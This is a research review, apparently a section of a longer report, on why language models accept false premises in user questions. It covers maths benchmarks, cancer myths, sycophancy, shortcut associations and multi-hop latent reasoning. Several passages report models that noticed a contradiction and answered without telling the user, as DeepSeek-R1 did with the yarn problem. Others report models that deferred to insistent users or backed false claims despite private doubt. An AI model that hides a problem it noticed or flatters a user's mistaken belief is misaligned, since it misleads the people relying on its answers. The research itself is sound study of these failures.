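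### Contradictions that models report when told to look

A reader can accept a made-up price in a maths problem because it contradicts nothing, but cannot accept every statement in a problem that contradicts itself. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Premise Critique Benchmark, a set of 1,200 flawed maths problems. Half contain an inserted statement that conflicts with another statement or with something that follows from several others. For example, one problem gives the share of German books in a library as 10% and then as 20%. The other half include a worked solution with a mistake in it and ask the model to finish it or to answer a related question.

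They gave each problem to 15 models twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. These are some of the results, from May 2025:

| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
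| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The unprompted rates for all 15 models ranged from 4.0% to 40.5%, and the prompted rates from 53.5% to 77.9%. So most models could find most of the flaws but rarely mentioned them unprompted.

A model that doesn't report a contradiction may still have checked for it and found it. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount she used as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this conflict repeatedly in its written reasoning. It eventually treated the quarter as a distraction, used 182, and gave its answer without mentioning the conflict to the user.

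Li and colleagues suspect that o4-mini often did the same. Its replies to the easy problems were 2.4 times as long when the problem was flawed, and those of the related o3-mini were 3.9 times as long. Some of that extra length probably came from working through the contradiction, so the 4.0% is a poor estimate of how often o4-mini noticed that something was wrong.

How often models reported a flaw depended heavily on its type. They reported direct contradictions most often, with DeepSeek-V3 above 55%, and rarely reported a mistake in a half-finished solution. This fits Madiraju's results. A model given two figures for the same quantity has to pick one before it can calculate, but it can carry on from a wrong number in a completed step. Models also reported flaws less often in harder problems, and DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest.

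### Patients' mistaken assumptions

A model can find the flaw in a maths problem from the problem alone, but for a medical question it usually has to compare the claim with what it already knows. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 questions written in the voice of patients and relatives. In one, the user's 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have told her that there will be no treatment. The user asks what to expect. A typical reply describes palliative care, although doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. In another, a patient who had chemotherapy after a diagnosis five years ago asks when the "chemotherapy pain" in their knee will end. After so long, the pain may well have another cause.

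In April 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting 27.2% of the false presuppositions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 19.8%, GPT-4 Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. Three cancer doctors had earlier rated answers to 25 real patients' questions and given GPT-4 Turbo the highest average score, 4.13 out of 5, so a model can give good medical answers and still fail to correct a patient's mistake. For the version published in 2026, Zhu and colleagues added newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but none of them corrected more than 43%.

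These rates are a poor measure of how often models miss such errors in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. They had a model write questions based on 994 cancer myths and answer them in a separate call, then kept only the questions where the answer failed to address the myth. They did this separately with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and doctors then removed the questions that made no medical sense. This selection partly determined those three models' scores. The 43% is more informative because the newer models weren't used to select the questions.

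Some of the questions also contain a presupposition only in a loose sense. In one, a family plans regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he should have them. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in places that dermatologists do not usually examine, such as the eyes, but the family did not assume otherwise. A model that answers without mentioning this has omitted something helpful, but it has not obviously accepted a falsehood.

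In August 2026, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen reported in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that models still rarely reject false presuppositions when answering questions that contain them. They also started the check for the models by giving each one the presupposition on its own and asking whether it was true. Without documents or extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions from Cancer-Myth, but it also rejected 67% of the true ones. On simpler facts about people and places, it rejected 92% of the false presuppositions and only 26% of the true ones.

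A high detection rate after an instruction to check is weak evidence that a model had a working check and just did not start it, because a model can also detect most false claims by rejecting nearly everything. Much of Gemini's apparent success in medicine comes from doing this. The Premise Critique Benchmark is less open to this objection because it counted a reply only if the reply identified the actual flaw. But it did not include sound problems with the same instruction, so its results don't measure how many flaws the models would have invented.

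A model can also be biased toward rejecting claims, even true ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rejected about 84% of the true medical presuppositions, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that the same model rated most false-premise questions from Reddit as sound. The two studies used different topics and prompts, so a model's tendency to object is apparently not fixed.

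### Four explanations

**Cooperation.** People accept presuppositions all the time, and conversation would be tedious if they didn't. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, gives the example "All Fred's children are asleep". A listener who didn't know that Fred had children usually adds this to what both sides take for granted, without demanding proof. Lewis called this accommodation. Under his rule, a presupposition "comes into existence" when someone says something that requires it, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies the idea to models that fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

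Accommodation explains Madiraju's main result well. A cooperative reader has no prior information about the $3 price, or about Fred's children, and so accepts what the speaker presupposes. The rule may not cover the grandmother's dancing, which conflicts with information the model already has. MIT lecture notes on Lewis raise the same problem, that a listener may accept a presupposition about something they have no view on but may not give up a prior belief for it. Accommodation also doesn't easily explain why a model fails to point out that a library is described as having two different shares of German books, since no reader can accept both.

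If models do accommodate false premises, a premise might become harder to correct once it has gone unchallenged. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real conversations between patients and doctors and found that wrong answers were about three times as common by the third question. After one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. These results would fit that explanation, but later questions may also be harder, and the study counted errors of every kind, not just failures to challenge a false premise.

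Li and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from problems with correct premises, and that later training favours replies that complete the task over replies that criticize it. A model that never challenged a premise would usually be right to go ahead. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition.

There is some evidence that training can make models more likely to check what a claim implies. Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, was trained on data that included questions with false premises. Guo and colleagues found that its rate of detecting and correcting implicit falsehoods was more than 12 percentage points higher. Its training also differed in other ways, so those questions may not explain the whole difference.

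A model may defer to a user who seems to believe a claim or want it confirmed. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. In tests run in December 2025, models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the strongest level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11 points.

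The models agreed more when users were more insistent, whether the claim was true or false, which is consistent with their responding to the user's attitude. But the two strongest levels of insistence also change the task. When a user asks for an article supporting a claim, a model may follow the instruction without deferring to the user's judgement. Models may also support a claim despite expressing uncertainty, as Sathyanathan and colleagues found in the written reasoning of 57% of 240 replies in which two of the models supported false claims.

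Researchers at Northeastern University likewise found that models shift their judgements towards whatever the user thinks will happen. But deference cannot be the only cause, because nobody has a stake in whether Jones sells something for $3, and in KaBLE the models corrected users more readily than they corrected Mary.

A model's compliance alone often fits several explanations. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests despite having the information to challenge them. The hospital group attributes this to sycophancy, but a model that had simply learned to complete tasks would also comply.

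The remaining explanation, which doesn't involve the user, is that part of the input may be so strongly associated with one answer that the model gives it before the rest of the input can count against it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that could fit both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They also asked about this fact separately for each scientist.

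GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 10–12% of the time, depending on how much it reasoned. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 3% of the time, though Gemini had helped write the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 24% with little reasoning to 6% with more, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 37% to 11%. Across these models and settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36–80% of the cases where it chose wrongly. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, the errors almost disappeared. The models could evidently compare two profiles and had many of the relevant facts, but they did not always use those facts when choosing.

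Hu and colleagues explain this as a competition between a shortcut and the right line of reasoning. In simplified form, their model is

odds of the shortcut answer = (frequency of the shortcut association / frequency of the right one) × (strength of the shortcut's pull / strength of the right one's pull)

Suppose a model's training text linked short distances with walking 20 times as often as it linked car washes with driving, and each link points equally strongly to its answer. The model would then favour walking to a nearby car wash by 20 to 1. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not help the model decide which association matters. The researchers expect that assumption to fail when short distances and car washes have often appeared together in the training text.

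They also tested everyday choices of this sort with 500 questions. In one, a mechanic wants to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The answer was implicit in the question, so missing facts are unlikely to explain these errors.

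The models made fewer mistakes about scientists when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame does not explain the mistakes. If a shortcut is responsible, it must be something more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular prize or university.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, looked for these links by removing single keywords from the questions. They measured

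effect of a keyword = preference for the wrong answer with it − preference without it

Single keywords often shifted the model's preference considerably, but the average size of the shift was similar in questions the model got right (0.50) and wrong (0.45), so a strong association is not in itself an error. Conflict between keywords was somewhat more common in the questions it got wrong, where 19.3% of keyword pairs shifted the preference in opposite directions, compared with 13.7% in those it got right.

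Their most direct evidence comes from a training experiment. They invented 50 pairs of people, trained three small models further on facts about them, and varied how often one person appeared with a fact that both shared. The more often a pairing appeared in training, the more it influenced the models' later answers. The measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. Because the researchers controlled the frequency themselves, the effect is causal, although its size varies a lot between models.

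Neither study tested false premises. In the scientist questions, the model has to choose between two competing names, whereas in the grandmother's message it would have to choose between writing the interview questions and objecting to them. The request plausibly looks routine because "remembers the end of the war" and "80" fit together so well in the training text, but this extends the theory beyond the evidence for it.

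### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations overlap. Training on human conversation could teach a model to accommodate, and training on human approval could teach it to defer. But the explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes only one part of the input.

Madiraju proposes a useful change, which is to tell models to rely only on facts in the original problem. If they had been accepting the $3 to be cooperative, they should now reject it about as often as they flag a useless premise. If they accept it because it gives them a ready calculation, they should still reject it less often. He also proposes testing premises that the problem contradicts. If accommodation explains their acceptance, models should object to these far more often than to premises that merely lack support, because a contradicted premise doesn't fill in missing information.

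Varying the source of a claim could help test whether a model fails to check it out of deference to the user. The grandmother's story could come from the user, a stranger's web page or another program, in the same words each time. A model that defers to its user should challenge the web page more often than the user, but one that has learned to get on with any task, or that follows a strong association, should treat all three sources much alike. KaBLE's comparison of first-person and third-person beliefs can't replace this test, because its questions were about what someone believed and did not build a task on the belief.

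To isolate the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for completing every task and the other for objecting when a premise is false. Both copies would start with the same knowledge and associations, so a large difference in how often they object would show that the rewards matter a lot.

Researchers could use the method of Tong and colleagues to study associations in a similar way. They would teach a model about invented people, including a fact about each person that rules out some claim, and vary only how often the training text contains phrases that make the claim sound familiar. They would then put the claim inside a request for something else. If familiar phrases suppress checking, the model should object less often as those phrases become more common, even when it can still state the contradicting fact every time someone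 asks.

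## Working out a consequence from several stored facts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which Scottish town the author of *Frankenstein* was born in. The question presupposes that the author was born in Scotland, which is false because Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and she was born in London. A current model has almost certainly stored both facts.

To detect the error, the model has to combine the two facts. The second fact is about Mary Shelley, but her name doesn't appear in the question, so the model has to identify her before it can recall where she was born. An unstated item that links two facts is called a bridge entity, and a question that depends on one, such as "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", is called a two-hop question.

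Questions that require combining two facts, called two-hop questions, are harder than questions about one fact, partly because the model has to recall both. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will recall both only 81% of the time. But models also miss many two-hop questions when they can reliably recall both facts.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedia facts. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets both single facts right:

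gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both single facts right)

Suppose a test has 200 two-hop questions, and the model knows both facts for 150 of them. If it answers 90 of those 150 correctly, the gap is 60/150, or 40%. The other 50 questions don't count, because a missing fact would be enough to explain a wrong answer.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. Its 18 tasks included going from a book to its author's year of birth and from a park to the capital of its country. In Llama 3 3B, a small open model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four of the tasks combined, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between the 70-billion model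 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model.

The gap was smaller for models that reasoned before answering. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o from the same company, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Two of the four tasks were about arithmetic and vocabulary, so these figures only roughly measure how well the models combined facts about the world.

### Why the second fact is hard to reach

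In the simplest account of a two-hop answer, the network's earlier layers identify the bridge entity and the later layers use it to look up the second fact. For the *Frankenstein* question, the hidden state would come to represent "Mary Shelley" partway through the network, and the layers after that would have to use it to retrieve "London".

Biran and colleagues supported this account in 2024 by decoding the intermediate answers from models' hidden states. The account suggests that a model can fail by identifying the author as Mary Shelley too late. The model can't send her name back to its first layer, and the information about her birthplace may be stored in layers that the computation has already passed.

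Models don't always work this way, even when they get the answer right. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, a method that shows which words a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't show up at all, even when the answer was correct. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions the assumption that the hops follow the order of the layers.

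A model can learn this kind of direct route from training text that mentions the film and the year together. The route would help much less in checking an unusual claim, whose parts may never have appeared together before. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

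The models tested, which date from around the time of GPT-4o, joined the facts at best 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country and 5% when it was a year. A year is probably a poor bridge because it is connected to so many things. The low rate for years suggests that these models would often fail at checks that require joining facts through a birth year.

### Facts from separate documents

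A model's training data will often state who wrote *Frankenstein* in one document and where Mary Shelley was born in another. The second document contains her name, so training on it teaches the network to produce "London" from her written name, but not necessarily from a hidden state that represents her in a middle layer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no earlier text could have linked an invented starting point directly to its answer. The models answered well when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew, so facts learned separately can sometimes be combined without written reasoning. Real facts may be easier to combine because they appear in many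 documents, some of which already use them as a step towards something else.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small network with eight layers. They trained it from scratch on an invented world in which each entity had 20 facts. The network saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. Call those the practised facts. The researchers then tested new two-hop questions:

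| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |

The network could answer every single-fact question, so it had stored the facts in all four cases. The outcome depended on whether its training had included using the second fact as a second step.

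By the fifth layer, the network clearly represented the bridge entity. To test whether this representation was the same each time, Zhang and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the network still answered correctly, and that change coincided with its improvement on new questions. The first hop was therefore working well.

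The problem was in the upper layers. When the network recalled a single fact, the answer had formed by the fifth layer, and the layers above only converted it into an output. A linear formula could predict their effect almost perfectly. A two-hop question required those same layers to do a second lookup, which they had never learned to do for unpractised facts.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts again, presented as hidden states instead of words, which substantially improved the failing cases. In the second, they looped the network, running the text through the same four layers twice. The second pass could look up the second fact in the layers that had learned it, and the network generalized to all four kinds of question.

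Looping doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built two separate invented worlds with 500 entities each. They trained small networks on all 10,000 single facts from both worlds, but on two-hop sentences from only the first, then tested them on two-hop questions about the second. An ordinary eight-layer network and two looped ones never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen used only two or four two-hop sentences per fact in training, and they note that a looped network can succeed with many more.

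They then designed a looped network that turns the result of the first pass back into the code the network uses for a written word, so the second pass starts as though the bridge entity were in the text. When training counted only the final answer of each sentence, two of their three versions answered 98–100% of the questions about the second world correctly.

Real language models, however, train on every word. When the two successful versions were trained this way, one never exceeded 1%. The other peaked at an average of 78% across six runs and then declined, finishing anywhere from 14% to 86%. During the decline, the network developed a compositionality gap. It could still recall both facts but could no longer use the second one as a second hop.

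These networks have only a few million parameters, and their training data is far more orderly than real text. They show how a network can store two facts without being able to combine them, but not how often this happens in a leading model.

### When both facts are in the prompt

Models can fail to combine facts even when both are in the prompt, so separate storage isn't the only obstacle. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1–2 trillion tokens of web text. One test gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. For example, given that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year, without writing any reasoning.

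In a similar test that stated the year directly, every model gave it 99.1–100% of the time. In the two-hop version, nearly every model scored within five points of 33.3%, the expected score for guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter models with the standard transformer design did clearly better, at about 50%. A model could reach that score by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the others. They lost most of this advantage when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements.

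The test was about 100 tokens long, so the models had no trouble with its length. They were trained only to predict web text, and even the largest are small by current standards. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more text may do better, and evidence from leading models shows that they do.

### Recent models without written reasoning

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested the leading models of late 2025 on questions that require chaining real facts. A typical question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which a famous person died. The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%.

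| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they let the network do more processing before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

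Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 without reasoning, answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of the full chains right. Gemini's results are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

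The models did much better when they could look up both facts separately. Asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question asked which element had that sum as its atomic number, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The first question names both items, so the network can recall the facts side by side and then add them, but the second requires a final lookup that can't begin until the network has the sum. Having to wait for an earlier result seems to cause more errors than the number of facts does.

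*ImplicitHop* (2026) compared how well three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) combine facts from the prompt and facts from memory, with reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 irrelevant chains, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions, even though they knew every fact. This is a compositionality gap of 36–63% in October 2026. At four hops or more, they answered at most 12% correctly.

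A second test in *ImplicitHop* used artificial networks of connected points. The three models named a direct neighbour of a point 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40%. When they had to verify an answer instead of naming one, they were close to chance by three steps. This suggests that judging whether a conclusion follows isn't necessarily easier than producing it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went considerably further. Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), using 24 prompts and running each at least 20 times per model. The system reported no reasoning tokens in any run. In four of the prompts, the model had to identify a capital city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differed in how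 they identified the city:

| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, yet adding that step cut its score by two thirds. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These limits are approximate because the test was informal and used hand-written questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the general result, reporting much higher scores for Astra on a set of multi-hop lookup tasks.

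Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, the same advantage Zhang and colleagues found in their eight-layer network. This explanation is still a hypothesis for Astra, and OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

### What writing down the bridge does

Once a model writes "Mary Shelley", her name is part of the text, and the network processes it from the first layer. The second hop is then an ordinary question about where Mary Shelley was born. This explains why Opus 4.5 could answer almost all of Greenblatt's chains when it wrote out its reasoning, but fewer than a third of the two-hop ones when it didn't.

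A model can use the bridge without writing it in the reply. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to produce short thoughts while processing a question and fed those thoughts back into an early layer. This raised accuracy on one set of two-hop questions from 33.5% to 54.9%, about the same as ordinary written reasoning (54.8%). On another set, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 43.1%, again matching written reasoning. Feeding the bridge back to the early layers seems to matter more than writing it in the reply.

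These models still got about half of the questions wrong. Writing out the steps doesn't help if the model recalls the wrong intermediate answer or never learned the second fact.

### False premises that take more than one step

In the tests so far, the model had to give the result of a chain. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) instead uses chains that contain something false, so the right response is to refuse the question. It has 700 questions, ten for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects, such as food, religion and sport.

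One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Answering it requires recalling that Nemati first carried Iran's flag at Rio in 2016, and then recalling who won the 125 kg class there. The winner was not Iranian, and Iran's only freestyle gold in Rio went to Hassan Yazdani in the 74 kg class.

The answer choices include Yazdani, two other real Iranian wrestlers, and "I do not know", which is correct. Yazdani is a tempting wrong answer because he matches the country, sport and Games but not the weight class.

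To build the dataset, Shafiei and colleagues used GPT-4o to find Wikipedia pages and Claude 3.5 Haiku to extract facts and draft questions from them. A reviewer then selected drafts and often rewrote them. The wrestling question began as a true one-hop question about when Nemati first carried the flag, and the reviewer added the false second hop. Another reviewer checked all 700 questions against Wikipedia and confirmed that 576 contained a falsehood. The team revised the other 124.

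They tested six models in February 2025. When a model chose "I do not know", they asked whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information:

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Identified false information as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% |
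| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

Four of the six models scored below 25% in the first column, the score expected from choosing at random among the four options. They evidently tended to choose the plausible names.

The second column may be a share of the "I do not know" answers. It can't be a share of all the questions, because for GPT-4o it is higher than the first column. If this reading is right, GPT-4o recognized the false premise in only about 6% of the questions (0.23 × 0.25), and Claude in about 11%. Most of Claude's apparent success would then be ordinary uncertainty.

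The type of hop made little difference. The models averaged 27.4% on questions that compare two things, 25.3% on those that go through a place and 23.0% on those that go through a time. They averaged 21.4% both on questions that go through another named entity, such as a person, and on those that look for something meeting several conditions. Comparisons, which make up only 8% of the dataset, had the highest average mainly because Claude scored 59.3% on them.

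Shafiei and colleagues also had four of the models write a brief explanation along with the answer, which let them write down the bridge. Only Qwen's score improved, from 19% to 22%. Claude stayed at 46%, GPT-4o fell from 23% to 20%, and Gemini fell from 29% to 18%. An explanation can go wrong from the start if it only justifies one of the names, so a model may need to question the premise before the extra writing helps.

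The dataset has several limits as a test of implication checks. The multiple-choice format lets a model succeed by being unsure, as the second column shows. It also gives the model an explicit alternative to accepting the falsehood, which an ordinary user's question doesn't. Some of the falsehoods don't need two hops. One question asks about football clubs that have won the FIFA World Cup, and a model can reject it just by knowing that only national teams play in it.

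Shafiei and colleagues' most important omission was not asking the models for the individual facts. A model that chose Yazdani might have lacked one or both facts (when Nemati carried the flag and which class Yazdani won), or it might have stored both and not combined them. Asking for each fact separately, and then asking directly whether an Iranian won the 125 kg class at those Games, would distinguish these cases.

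### Catching an error in an immediate answer

A model that answers at once can detect a contradiction only if it can derive it without writing out the steps. For the *Frankenstein* question, it would have to connect the book to Mary Shelley, and her to London, before it began a reply about Scottish towns. Many models from 2025 would often miss a consequence that took two hops, and nearly all would miss one that took four. Astra can evidently go further, so one model may miss a false premise that another would detect.

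The scores probably overstate how often models would catch such errors, because every question in these tests spells out the chain to follow. With a false premise, the model often has to find the chain itself. The grandmother's message, for instance, doesn't include a question about when she was born. But it mentions both her age and the war, so a model could recall when the war ended and work out her birth year in parallel. Greenblatt's results suggest this is easier than following a chain.

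A long reply might also give the model more time to detect the contradiction. The numbers that Greenblatt added to the prompts improved the scores even though they contained no information, and writing a list of interview questions could allow latent reasoning in a similar way. But the model might already have written several questions about the dancing before it detected the contradiction, and it would then have to retract them.

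## Comparing a claim with dates, ages and physical limits

A model can recall the right facts and derive the right consequence but still accept an impossible claim if it doesn't recognize that two numbers can't both be right. Suppose a user writes that their brother has just run a marathon in 1 hour 20 minutes, and asks for a toast. A marathon is 42.195 km, so he would have averaged about 31.6 km/h, or 45.5 seconds per 400 metres. Only elite sprinters can run a single 400 metres that fast (the world record is 43.03 seconds), and he would have had to keep up that speed for another 104 laps.

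He probably ran a half marathon, for which 1 hour 20 minutes is a good amateur time. To catch the mistake, a model needs:

- A conversion. It has to put the claim and the limit in the same units, here by dividing 42.195 km by 1⅓ hours. A model that recalls that the fastest marathons take about two hours can compare the times directly and skip the speeds.
- A limit, such as the marathon record or the speed of a sprinter.
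- A sense of how far beyond the limit is impossible. A time of 1 hour 55 minutes would also be a record, and the claim would almost certainly be false, but runners do break records. Nobody can hold close to a sprinter's pace for 80 minutes.

Physical limits are probably the hardest of these to learn from text, because few documents state how far a record could fall. Dates are easier. The grandmother in the earlier example was born only a year after the war ended, but that still makes her memory of it impossible.

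### Comparing known dates

In early experiments, models had trouble even with dates they knew. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies until the models could give people's birth dates with nearly 100% accuracy. They then trained the models to use those dates, for example by subtracting one person's birth month from another's. The models had trouble classifying or comparing the dates unless they wrote out the relevant facts first, both in training and in testing. Training with written steps did not teach them to make the comparison without those steps.

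*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) provided an early test of date comparisons that a question only implies. It introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that don't spell out the reasoning steps needed to answer them, about three on average. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) points out that the title question would be much more explicit if it asked whether Aristotle was alive when the laptop was invented. The questions still help the model, because asking whether Aristotle used a laptop invites doubt in a way that asking for a list of the files on his laptop would not.

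Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models could order events whose dates they knew. They asked each model for the year of every event, kept only the events it dated correctly, and then asked it to put shuffled lists of those events in order. GPT-4.1 always ordered two twentieth-century events correctly, but it ordered five events perfectly in only 45% of trials, ten in 10%, and twenty in none. Even in the lists of twenty, more than 90% of the pairs were in the right order. A single comparison was therefore easy for the model, but errors accumulated when it had to keep many dates consistent.

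In the same study, GPT-4.1 judged whether US presidents could have done certain things in office, such as flying in an aeroplane. In batches of 6 and 20 statements, it was right at least 98% of the time. Its few errors were mostly close calls, such as rejecting the claim that Zachary Taylor appeared in a photograph while president (1849–50), when photography was about a decade old. More surprisingly, it accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama had used generative AI in office.

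GPT-4.1 did worse when it had to compare several lifetimes at once. The researchers asked whether groups of presidents had all been alive at the same time, which is true if

latest birth year ≤ earliest death year

In batches with equal numbers of true and false cases, the model's accuracy fell from 95% for pairs to 91% for groups of three and 85% for groups of four. In most of its errors on the larger groups, the model denied an overlap that existed. It may have judged the groups by whether the presidents seemed to belong to the same era.

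An earlier version of the test suggests something similar. When asked whether Rutherford B. Hayes could have exchanged a letter with Dwight D. Eisenhower, GPT-4.1 first answered no, then noted that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893 and concluded that contact was possible but implausible. Eisenhower was two when Hayes died, so the model's doubt was reasonable, but it gave its first answer before comparing the dates.

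Written reasoning almost eliminated ordering errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, put lists of up to 43 presidents in the correct order every time. With little or no reasoning, both models did about as badly as GPT-4.1 on long lists.

Reasoning also helped the models apply a condition to each item. When they had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them, Claude chose exactly the right names in 2 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 98 with it. GPT-5 at medium effort did so in all 100, and GPT-4.1 in none. This result is less conclusive about comparison, because the researchers had checked that the models knew when each president took office but had not checked that they knew where each was born.

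### Modern objects in old photographs

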